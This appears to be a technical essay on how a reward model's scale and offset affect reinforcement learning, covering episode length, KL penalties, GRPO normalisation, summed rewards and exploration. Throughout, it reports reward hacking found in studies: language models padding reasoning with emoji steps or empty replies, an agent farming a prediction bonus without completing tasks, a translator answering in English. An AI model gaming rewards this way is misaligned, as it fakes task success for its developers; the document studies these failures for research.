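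Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems. The reward combined a mark for the correct answer with scores from a process reward model, which rates each reasoning step. The number of steps grew sharply, and accuracy fell below that achieved by rewarding correct answers alone. One response began with sensible steps scoring between 0.93 and 0.98, then continued with steps of a single word or an emoji, for a total return of 146.42. The process reward model scored the meaningless steps far lower, at 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still added to the return, while stopping would have added nothing.

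In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found failures in both directions. When they added up step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Length was only part of the cause, since the reward model also favoured steps that discussed a problem over steps that solved it. In another variant, they subtracted from each step's score the average step score of other responses to the same prompt. Responses with more steps then lost more, and the model learned to put its whole response into a single, very long step.

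Length penalties can also do harm. In *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026), agents that search for information over several turns averaged 5.41 turns and 29.50% accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning. With a length penalty, they averaged 4.66 turns and 22.58%. Another training method in the comparison reached 29.60% with 4.93 turns, so searches can be somewhat shorter without losing accuracy. It seems more likely that the penalty ended some searches too early. This is weaker evidence about constant offsets than the EarlyTerm tasks provide, because the penalty was deliberate and may not have been the same at every step.

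### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a fixed horizon, which makes every episode last the same number of steps. In the example with two routes, suppose every episode lasts 8 steps and the agent can wait at the goal for a true reward of 0. The model with an offset of 2 then predicts +1 for each step of travel and +2 for each step of waiting. The predicted total is 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13 for the short route and 8 for the long one, so the predicted gap matches the true gap of 5. However, a fixed horizon requires simulating or actually running the waiting steps, which may be impossible after a robot has fallen over. The reward model must also have the same offset on those steps, although its training data may contain none of them.

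Kostrikov and colleagues keep variable episode lengths but add an absorbing state, marked by an extra input, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. With this change, their agent learned the robot-arm task that it had failed to learn with the positive reward. Jena and colleagues found the method slower than GAIL in their tests and less reliable when episodes could end in several ways. It succeeded in only 26% of GoToDoor episodes, 70% in RedBlueDoors and 76% in DistShift. They argue that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, so a large reward for that state makes opening the wrong door look almost as good as opening the right one. The method also requires access to the environment's code, which designers may not have.

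A correction to the final reward achieves the same thing without simulating the absorbing state. If the model's offset continued forever after the end, its value as seen from the last step would be

γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ).

Adding this to the last reward makes the offset's total contribution, measured from the start of the episode,

b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀb/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ),

which no longer depends on T. This is the same constant as in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9 and b = 2, the short route gets 5.4 from its steps and 14.6 from the correction, the long one gets 11.4 and 8.6, and both totals are 20.

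Kostrikov and colleagues tried the correction with a learned absorbing reward and found it "much less stable" than simulating the absorbing state. One likely reason is that the correction is large. At γ = 0.99, an offset of b = 2 requires a final correction of 198, and any error in the estimate of b is multiplied by 99. Without discounting, the correction would be infinite, so a designer would need to fix a horizon H and add b(H − T) instead. If b is known, subtracting it from every reward is easier. The true reward in the absorbing state is zero, so the model's prediction there is an estimate of b, but only if the training data covered that state.

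Comparisons between clips of unequal length can reveal the offset during reward learning. For the complete routes with true returns of −3 and −8, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the shorter route should win 99.3% of comparisons, but the model with an offset of 2 predicts that it wins only 0.7%. Training on such comparisons would quickly correct the model, provided that judges treat length exactly as the total reward does. If they favour long clips as though each extra step were worth k, the learned reward acquires an offset of k.

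Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, tried a related method in which the clips included zero-reward steps in the absorbing state. They generated preferences from regret, so the learned function should approximate the advantage, whose highest value in every state is 0. Across 30 grid worlds, the extra steps moved the learned function's highest values closer to 0 but not all the way. When the researchers used the learned function as a reward, the extra steps detectably improved performance at only one of the dataset sizes they tried. The method seems to make the offset less arbitrary but not safe to ignore.

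For language models that earn a score at each reasoning step, researchers have mostly changed how the scores combine:

- **Subtract and cap.** Gao and colleagues subtract a threshold from each score and replace anything above zero with zero. Most steps then earn nothing and bad ones lose points, so padding can't pay. If the threshold is too high, however, ordinary steps lose points as well and the model has a reason to stop early.
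- **Differences.** They also tried rewarding the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. The differences cancel along the response, as they do in potential shaping, so repetition can't raise the total indefinitely. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses differences in estimated accuracy for a similar reason, but finds that most of them are zero, which leaves little to learn from.
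- **The minimum.** Cheng and colleagues use the lowest step score instead of the sum. Adding b to every score adds b to the minimum, however many steps there are. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps, but around step 270 the model began to exploit the scores with empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you."
- **The average.** Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, include a reward in which 40% of the weight goes to the share of steps marked correct. An offset in the step scores would again shift all responses equally, but padding can still pay. A response with 3 correct steps out of 4 gets 0.30 from this part, and 16 trivial correct steps would raise that to 0.38.

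Gao and colleagues report that both of their methods stabilised training in all their tests.

### Episodes that are cut off

An episode can also stop for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a time limit. Learning algorithms distinguish termination, after which the future is worth zero, from truncation, where recording stops but the future still has value. Confusing the two creates a bias even if the reward model is perfect.

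*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a robot that a human expert could stop during training. When the algorithm treated each stop as termination, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the added reward was always zero, because ending early removed all the reward the robot could still have earned. The remedy was to treat the stop as truncation and keep using the estimated value of the next state.

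Potential shaping has a similar weakness. After n steps it leaves a term that depends on the final state, γⁿΦ(sₙ), which vanishes only if the episode goes on forever or ends at zero potential. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that this term can change the best policy when episodes are finite. Suppose an agent starts at zero potential with γ = 0.9 and has three steps. On the third step it can either reach a goal for a true reward of 5, worth 4.05 after discounting, or stop in a state with a potential of 10 and no true reward. If the goal's potential is zero, stopping looks better because it earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from shaping alone.

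A constant offset does harm for the same reason, since it amounts to a potential that isn't zero where the episode ends.

Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends restores the original ranking, but Cipollone and colleagues point out a drawback when the only true reward is at the goal. All episodes that miss the goal then have the same return, however close they came, so the shaping gives less lasting guidance to exploration. They instead keep the non-zero potentials for a learner that explores, and train a second learner on the same experience with the original rewards. If the cut-off is only a truncation, a simpler option is to add an estimate of the future return from sₙ. Under shaping, that return is V(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ), where V is the true value. Once discounted, the estimate contributes an extra −γⁿΦ(sₙ), which cancels the leftover term.

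### What to look for in training logs

The clearest warning sign is drift in episode length. If episodes grow towards the time limit and the predicted return rises but true success does not, the offset is probably too high. If episodes get shorter and more of them end in failure, the offset is probably too low. Recording why each episode ended helps, because average length doesn't show whether the agent is reaching the goal faster or ending episodes early without reaching it.

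*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that longer responses can improve accuracy on hard problems by leaving room for reasoning and self-correction. Length alone therefore doesn't show that something is wrong, and the logs need a measure of success that doesn't come from the reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a run in which the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and the reward for their intermediate content rose while the reward for correct outcomes fell.

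For language models, the number of steps and the number of tokens need separate records, since Cheng and colleagues' single-step responses would have looked short when counted in steps and very long when counted in tokens. They also logged the share of responses cut off at the maximum length. In one run, this share was zero among responses marked correct until training step 361, and training collapsed at step 365, so checking the logs every 50 steps would have missed the warning.

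A useful control is to train one agent with the same constant reward at every step. If it does about as well as the agent trained on the reward model, as happened in Empty, the result is little evidence of the model's quality. A quicker check is to add small positive and negative constants to every predicted reward in saved episodes and see whether the episodes' ranking changes. If the ranking changes and the model learned from equal-length comparisons, the ranking depends on a constant that the data did not determine.

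Small tasks with predictable transitions and no discounting can be checked for the problem before training. Knox and colleagues (2023) look for the loop, a path that returns to its starting state, with the highest total predicted reward. If that total is positive, the best policy under the model never ends the episode, because each trip round the loop adds more reward. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy does end the episode. The researchers compared agents trained with the learned function as a reward against agents that took the action it scored highest. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which agent would do better.

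## How the training algorithm uses the scale and offset

Even when the agent cannot change the length of an episode, an affine copy of the true reward is only certain to be harmless if the algorithm maximises only expected reward and reaches the maximum. Training rarely meets both conditions. The objective often includes a penalty or a second reward, and then the scale of the first reward affects which policy is best. Training also tends to stop before the maximum, and the scale and offset can affect how much the policy has improved by then.

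### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the policy maximises its expected score on each prompt minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the price of moving away. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the best policy as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

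where y is a response, r(y) its score, π_ref the reference policy and Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from a balance. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has to be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

For any two responses Z cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is

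π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the better one scores 1 more, and β is 0.5. The best policy then makes the better response exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so it gives the better response 88% of the time. If a reward model halves the gap in scores, the probability ratio drops to exp(1), or about 2.7, and the better response's share drops to 73%. If the reward model doubles the gap, that share rises to 98%. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying the reward by a has the same effect as dividing β by a.

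A wrong scale is therefore easy to correct by tuning β for the reward model in use. It causes problems when a designer replaces the reward model but keeps the old β. If the new model has half the scale, the policy stays closer to the reference than intended, and in the example the regret against always giving the better response rises from 0.12 to 0.27. If the new model has twice the scale, the penalty is weaker relative to the reward. This doesn't reduce the true reward if the model is a perfect affine copy, but designers use the penalty largely because their reward models are not perfect copies.

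The offset cancels out of the ratio, even if it differs between prompts, so scoring every medical answer 2 points too low does no harm, with or without the penalty.

A scale that differs between prompts does matter, since it amounts to a different β for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues use this on purpose. They want a model that does well on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They prove that ordinary training with a KL penalty finds the best policy for pass@k if it multiplies the reward for a correct answer by

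k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹,

where p* is the success rate of that best policy on the prompt. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.03 on a problem that the reference model already solves 80% of the time, and about 0.89 on one that it solves 10% of the time. On the easy problem the best success rate is then 81%, whereas it would have been 97% without the multiplier. On the hard problem it is 40% instead of 45%. So the policy barely moves on the easy problem and moves almost as far as before on the hard one.

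For example, if a reward model happens to give answers to legal questions unusually similar scores, the policy will stay near the reference policy on those questions, even if the model ranks every answer correctly.

### Group normalisation

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, whatever the scale. The scale and offset can still affect individual updates. The simplest policy-gradient methods sample a response and raise its probability in proportion to its score. Take two equally likely responses with scores of 1 and 0. If training samples the first, that response's logit (the number that determines its probability) rises by 0.5 times the learning rate. If training samples the second, nothing changes, so the average change is 0.25 times the learning rate. Now add 10 to both scores. The changes to the first response's logit become +5.5 and −5, which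 still average 0.25, but training needs far more samples to distinguish the better response. If training first subtracts the average score from both scores, the change is 0.25 whichever response it samples, with or without the offset.

Group normalisation does this subtraction using other responses to the same prompt. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, set out the two common versions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models to reason, gives each response the advantage

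A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. The other method, RLOO, subtracts the mean score of the other responses and doesn't divide by anything.

If a model predicts ar + b, the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation aσ, so GRPO's advantage becomes

(ar + b − aμ − b)/(aσ) = (r − μ)/σ,

as before. The cancellation takes place within one prompt, so a and b can be different for every prompt. RLOO and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without the division, cancel only b. The scale stays in the advantages and makes the updates larger or smaller. The table shows this for the three options worth 1, 2 and 5.

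| Scores | Minus the group mean | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 (true rewards) | −1.67, −0.67, 2.33 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
| 10.2, 10.4, 11.0 (affine copy) | −0.33, −0.13, 0.47 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
| 1, 4, 5 (right order, wrong gaps) | −2.33, 0.67, 1.67 | −1.37, 0.39, 0.98 |

In the last row, the second option is worth less than average but gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely at first. Normalisation removes only errors that the whole group shares. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SetGRPO* that changing one response's score also shifts the advantages of all the others.

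GRPO divides the reward part of the update by σ but not the penalty, which changes the update's direction in the same way as multiplying β by σ. The reward model's scale no longer matters, but the penalty is weakest relative to the reward on prompts where the responses' scores differ least.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by σ helps because it gives each prompt its own step size. When a verifier marks each response 1 or 0 and the policy succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)). The division therefore doubles the update on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and multiplies it by about 10 on one that it solves 1% of the time. Ge and colleagues prove that where σ is small, the expected reward on that prompt also curves less as the policy's parameters change, so larger steps are safe. Their guarantee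 on the speed of learning is better than the one for unnormalised training if σ is below 0.4 on average. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that updates for different prompts don't interfere with each other.

Their experiments on mathematics problems only partly support this. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation beat both no division and division by a single number for all prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the methods were statistically indistinguishable.

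Sometimes the scale of a prompt's rewards contains information that the designer wants to keep. Lin and colleagues train agents to read small details in very large photographs. They ask the same question about several versions of a photo that have different correct answers, so an agent that guesses from common sense cannot get all of them right. To encourage the agent to solve the whole set, they multiply all the advantages on one version by a factor that grows as the agent does better on the others. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this factor, so they divide by one number for the whole batch. Their agent solved 63.3% of the test sets, compared with 58.7% without the factor and 59.3% with ordinary GRPO. GRPO's division would also cancel the pass@k multiplier if that multiplier were applied to the rewards first.

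### How normalisation magnified a small reward

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a negligible reward into the main one. Suppose an agent gets 10 for completing a task, 0 for failing, and a tiny bonus for something else. In a group of four attempts where one succeeds, the success gets an advantage of 1.73. In another group, all four attempts fail and their bonuses are 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. The attempt with the largest bonus gets an advantage of 1.47, almost as much as the success. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the two advantages would be 7.5 and 0.05. Dividing all the bonuses by 10 wouldn't change the 1.47, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

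*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found this effect in agents trained on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step the agent also had to predict what it would observe next, and it received a bonus of λ times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. With λ = 0.1, these bonuses could never add up to more than 0.1 over an episode, while completing the task earned 10. The bonus resembles potential shaping, but its potential depends on the agent's predictions, so the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover it.

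With a model of 4 billion parameters, the success rate rose to 34.4% by step 25 of training and then fell, reaching zero at step 85. By the end, the agent's predictions were always right, but its episodes ran to the 50-step limit and it never completed a task. It could earn the bonus by staying in a predictable situation, without making progress. Models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed.

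Wang then tested whether the coefficient λ cancels. Runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, with final success rates of 0% or 1%. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend across the tenfold range of λ. (They could exceed the 1.73 in the example because the software normalised up to 200 individual steps together.) However, the agents also received a small penalty for invalid actions. Once λ is so small that this penalty accounts for most of the differences within a group, reducing λ further does weaken the bonus.

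Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate to 51.6%, against 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, though the success rate reached only 39.6%. Turning off the division after the collapse did not help. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the gap between 51.6% and 49.5% means little, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall to zero in every run.

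These results are consistent with those of Ge and colleagues, who used rewards of 1 and 0. With such rewards, a group where every response fails has no differences to magnify, and GRPO skips it. Small differences appear when the reward is a fine-grained score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it amplifies noise in such rewards. It seems reasonable to divide when a verifier marks answers right or wrong, and to be wary of dividing when a reward model gives graded scores or the reward includes small bonuses.

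### Sums of several rewards

Designers often add up scores for different qualities, such as accuracy and readability. Suppose two options are worth (5, 1) and (3, 2) on two criteria and the true reward is the sum, so the first option wins by 6 to 5. If the model for the second criterion gives scores 10 times too large, the totals become 15 and 23, and the second option wins. The summed scores are not an affine copy of the true total, even though each model is an affine copy of the reward for its own criterion. The order reverses when the second model's scale is more than twice the first's. Offsets don't affect the order, since each one adds the same amount to both totals.

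Whenever another term of the objective has fixed units, the reward model's scale has to match them. Such terms include KL penalties, length penalties and entropy bonuses, which reward the policy for staying random.

GRPO's normalisation doesn't fix this, because it rescales the total reward and so cancels only a factor that all the component rewards share. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward's influence under GRPO grows with the spread of its scores. For a large group and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has very little influence on training.

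Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards. They prove that giving each reward its own positive scale and offset never changes the order of the advantages in MO-GRPO, but can change it in GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

The researchers first tested MO-GRPO on a choice among 50 options. Three noisy rewards measured the same underlying value, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the researchers subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the two conflict. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO improved all three and found a better policy sooner.

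They then trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The two rewards were BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score, which varied more. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows how often a separate language model, judging overall quality, chose the trained model's translation over the original model's.

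| Method | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one example, the GRPO model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and got a readability score of 0.99. With two other models, GRPO did improve overall results, beating the original in 53% and 66% of comparisons, but MO-GRPO won 88.8% and 76.8%.

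Separate normalisation makes the result independent of the scales, but it doesn't recover the right trade-off. If a group contains only the options worth (5, 1) and (3, 2), the first gets +1 and −1 on the two criteria and the second gets −1 and +1, so they tie even though the first is worth more in total. This happens whenever two options each score higher on one criterion, whatever the size of the differences. A designer who knows how much each criterion should count would do better to calibrate the scales than to remove their effect by normalising. Wang also tried normalising the prediction bonus separately and capping its contribution. This prevented the collapse, but success reached only 31.2%, compared with 49.5% for agents without the bonus.

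When rewards are multiplied instead of added, their offsets can change which response ranks first. Li and colleagues multiply a quality score by a diversity score between 0 and 1 because they found that differing scales make a simple sum hard to balance. Rescaling either score rescales every product equally and leaves the order alone, but adding a constant may not. For example, a response with quality 3 and diversity 0.4 scores 1.2, ahead of one with quality 1 and diversity 1. After adding 2 to both quality scores, the products are 2 and 3, and the second response ranks first. This matters when the quality score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, because its offset is arbitrary. If the model's scores are negative, a higher diversity score lowers the product.

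### Constraints and thresholds

The correct value for a fixed threshold depends on both the scale and the offset. Suppose a system shows users only responses with a true reward above 3. Of three responses worth 1, 2 and 5, only the third should pass. The model that predicts 10.2, 10.4 and 11.0 ranks them correctly, but all three pass because every prediction is above 3. The equivalent threshold for this model is 0.2 × 3 + 10 = 10.6, and finding it requires some examples whose true reward is known.

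The scale and offset also matter when a reward model's scores are used in a constraint. A designer might maximise helpfulness on the condition that the average harm score stays below 0.1. If the harm model halves every score, the condition allows twice as much harm. If it adds 0.1 to every score, even a harmless policy fails the condition. The reward model for helpfulness can have any positive scale and any offset if its score is the only term in the objective, because the condition does not use that score.

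### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A reward model can have the right optimum and still be of little use if training takes too long to approach it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* traces slow learning to low reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses.

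The simplest kind of policy has a separate logit for each response. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the logit of response y is

π(y) × (r(y) − average score).

A response affects training only if it is reasonably likely and its score differs from the average. When all the likely responses score about the same, every gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. The paper proves that it can't when the variance is low, because the higher derivatives of the objective are then small as well. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

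(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores. The theorem covers language models that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². If a reward model shrinks all its scores to a tenth of their size, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the lower bound on training time rises by a factor of about 4.6. But without a KL penalty, training takes ten times as long, because every gradient is a tenth as large. Raising the learning rate tenfold cancels this slowdown. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, largely compensate automatically.

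A harder problem arises when a reward model puts the large gaps in its scores between the wrong responses, and no learning rate or change of scale solves it. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B about half the time each and C once in a million times, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model that predicts 0, 0.01 and 1 ranks them perfectly and uses the full range from 0 to 1. But the gap between A and B, the only responses that training will normally sample, is 50 times too small, and the reward variance is more than 2,000 times too low. An affine copy of the true reward can't have this fault, because it scales every gap by the same factor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would enlarge the gap between A and B again, along with any noise in their scores.

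The paper's second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some reward model with perfect ranking accuracy makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while another that gets almost every comparison wrong makes it rise quickly. The second model gives a very high score to one good response and ranks the rest badly. The proof uses simple policies with one logit per response. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy well and others badly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

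The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but shrank the differences between scores. They put all six on the same overall scale so that the variance reflected how well each model separated the policy's responses. The five trained models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's responses and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the sixth.

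Training used RLOO for six epochs (passes through the prompts), with three runs for each reward model. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. Its correlation with an average of the two was the highest, at 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to deliberately including a perfectly accurate model whose rewards were squeezed into a narrow range.

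During the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward, whose variance was only 0.26. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect model and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers used four publicly available reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train several smaller language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true reward. High variance makes the policy change quickly, and accuracy helps determine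 whether the changes are useful. Neither can be determined from a benchmark score alone, because the variance depends on the policy being trained.

### Offsets and exploration

Policy-gradient methods can remove an offset by subtracting a mean. Value-based methods learn the value Q of each action and usually choose the action with the highest value. They have no step that removes an offset, so it can change which actions they try.

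Suppose a learner repeatedly faces the same choice between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 2. It starts with an estimate of 0 for each and always picks the action with the higher estimate. If it happens to try the first action, it updates that estimate to 1 and never tries the second. An offset of +3 widens the gap, because the estimates become 4 and 0, so the learner still never tries the second action. With an offset of −3, the first action earns −2, which is below the estimate of 0 for the second. The learner then tries the second action, gets −1, and correctly prefers it from then on.

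Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, explain the effect as a change in the starting estimates. An offset b shifts every true value by b/(1 − γ), but a neural network's initial estimates stay near 0. This is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting the estimates at −b/(1 − γ). With b = −1 and γ = 0.99, every action in effect starts with an estimate of 100. The estimate for an action falls once the learner tries it, so the learner moves on to actions it has not tried. With a positive offset, untried actions have lower estimates than familiar ones.

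In five simple navigation and control tasks, Sun and colleagues found that an offset of −0.5 helped a standard value-based learner explore. They also tried a well-known curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus is always positive, and adding it made the learner perform worse than it did without one, but the bonus helped after they shifted it below zero.

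In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records. It may greatly overestimate the value of an action missing from those records, and it cannot try the action to correct the estimate. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a positive offset reduced this risk and improved performance, while a negative offset made performance worse. The same offset can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the agent gets its data.

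Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. They trained a value-based learner to control an evolutionary algorithm on OneMax, a puzzle in which the algorithm must find a hidden string of n bits and receives only the number of correct bits in each guess. At each iteration, the learner chooses how many guesses to make. The aim is to find the string in as few guesses as possible, and the reward at each iteration is the improvement in the best guess minus the number of guesses used.

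The table shows the average number of guesses needed by the best policies from 10 training runs, for different constants added to the reward.

| Offset | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 282 | 679 | 1,578 | 2,564 |
| +3 | 283 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,584 |
| +1 | 283 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,581 |
| None | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 250 | 568 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 252 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
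| −5 | 250 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Policy derived from theory | 272 | 583 | 1,233 | 1,883 |
| Near-optimal policy | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

Every learner with a negative offset did better than every learner with a positive one. On puzzles larger than 50 bits, the learners with positive offsets never came close to the policy from theory. The default learner explored too little, and later in training it mostly chose the smallest number of candidates everywhere. Making it choose at random more often, up to half the time, did not fix this.

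Exploration may not be the whole explanation. A run ends when the algorithm solves the puzzle, so a negative offset also favours solving it in fewer iterations, which means trying more candidates at once. A positive offset of 3 can make the reward for a small iteration positive, since the smallest choice uses only about two guesses. However, offsets of +1 and +3 gave almost identical results, although +1 is too small to have that effect. This suggests that the learners settled on the same poor policy in both cases. The learners with negative offsets also changed their policies much more during training, as expected if the offset affects exploration.

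The scale of the reward also affected training. Dividing the original reward by n does not change the best policy for a given puzzle size, but it reduced the number of guesses from 644 to 584 at n = 100 and from 2,500 to 2,078 at n = 300. The learner found these good policies early in training and later lost them.

The best offset varied with n, so Nguyen and colleagues also set it automatically, at minus 0.2 times the size of the median reward during an initial period of random choices. This gave 542 guesses at n = 100 and 1,830 at n = 300, about as good as the results with the best hand-chosen offset. The factor of 0.2 came from the same experiments, so another task may need a different one.

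*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reuses these results for the value-based learner, so it does not independently confirm the effect of offsets. It adds a comparison with PPO, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function. PPO did poorly with both the original reward and the reward divided by n. It settled on a poor policy too soon with the original reward, while with the smaller one it kept changing its policy and also ended up stuck after two million training steps.

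## Measuring how far a reward model is from an affine copy

A trained reward model is almost never an exact affine copy of the true reward, so its users have to measure how close it is. This is easiest in a one-step task with some trusted reward values, such as careful expert scores for a few hundred responses.

### Fitting a scale and an offset

Least squares finds the line ar + b that best matches the model's predictions r̂ to the trusted rewards r. If m is the mean trusted reward and m̂ the mean prediction, then

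a = Σ(r − m)(r̂ − m̂) / Σ(r − m)² and b = m̂ − am.

The residual error of each prediction is r̂ − (ar + b). Here is an example with five outcomes.

| Outcome | True reward | Prediction | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 12.2 | 12.0 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.4 | 12.5 | −0.1 |

The mean true reward is 3 and the mean prediction is 11.5. Multiplying each outcome's two deviations from these means and adding the products gives 1.8 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.8 = 5. The squared deviations of the true rewards add up to 10, so a = 5/10 = 0.5 and b = 11.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 10. Removing the scale and offset reduces the mean squared error from 72.8 to 0.02. Dividing a residual by a = 0.5 converts it to units of true reward, so the largest residual, 0.2, becomes 0.4.

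Noise in the trusted scores makes the fitted scale too small and the residuals too large. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true rewards, the fitted scale is 20% too small. Having experts score some responses twice gives an estimate of the noise.

The next step is to repeat the fit within subgroups, because one line may not fit them all. Suppose short answers worth 1, 2 and 3 get predictions of 1, 2 and 3, and long answers worth the same get 3, 4 and 5. A separate line fits each group perfectly, but the pooled line is r + 1, with a residual of −1 for every short answer and +1 for every long one. If the policy can give either kind of answer to the same question, this error is harmful, because a long answer worth 2 outscores a short one worth 3. As shown earlier, the same residuals would be harmless if the groups were different kinds of question, because the policy can't choose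 the question. It therefore makes sense to define the subgroups by things the policy can change, such as length, tone or format.

### How much regret the residual error allows

Suppose a reward model stays within ε of aR + b everywhere, with a greater than zero, in a task that never ends. The errors at each step are at most ε, so over a whole run they add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). For any policy π, the expected return Ĵ(π) under the model therefore lies within ε/(1 − γ) of aJ(π) + b/(1 − γ). Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the model. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π*),

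aJ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≥ aJ(π*) − ε/(1 − γ).

Rearranging gives a limit on the regret:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε / (a(1 − γ)).

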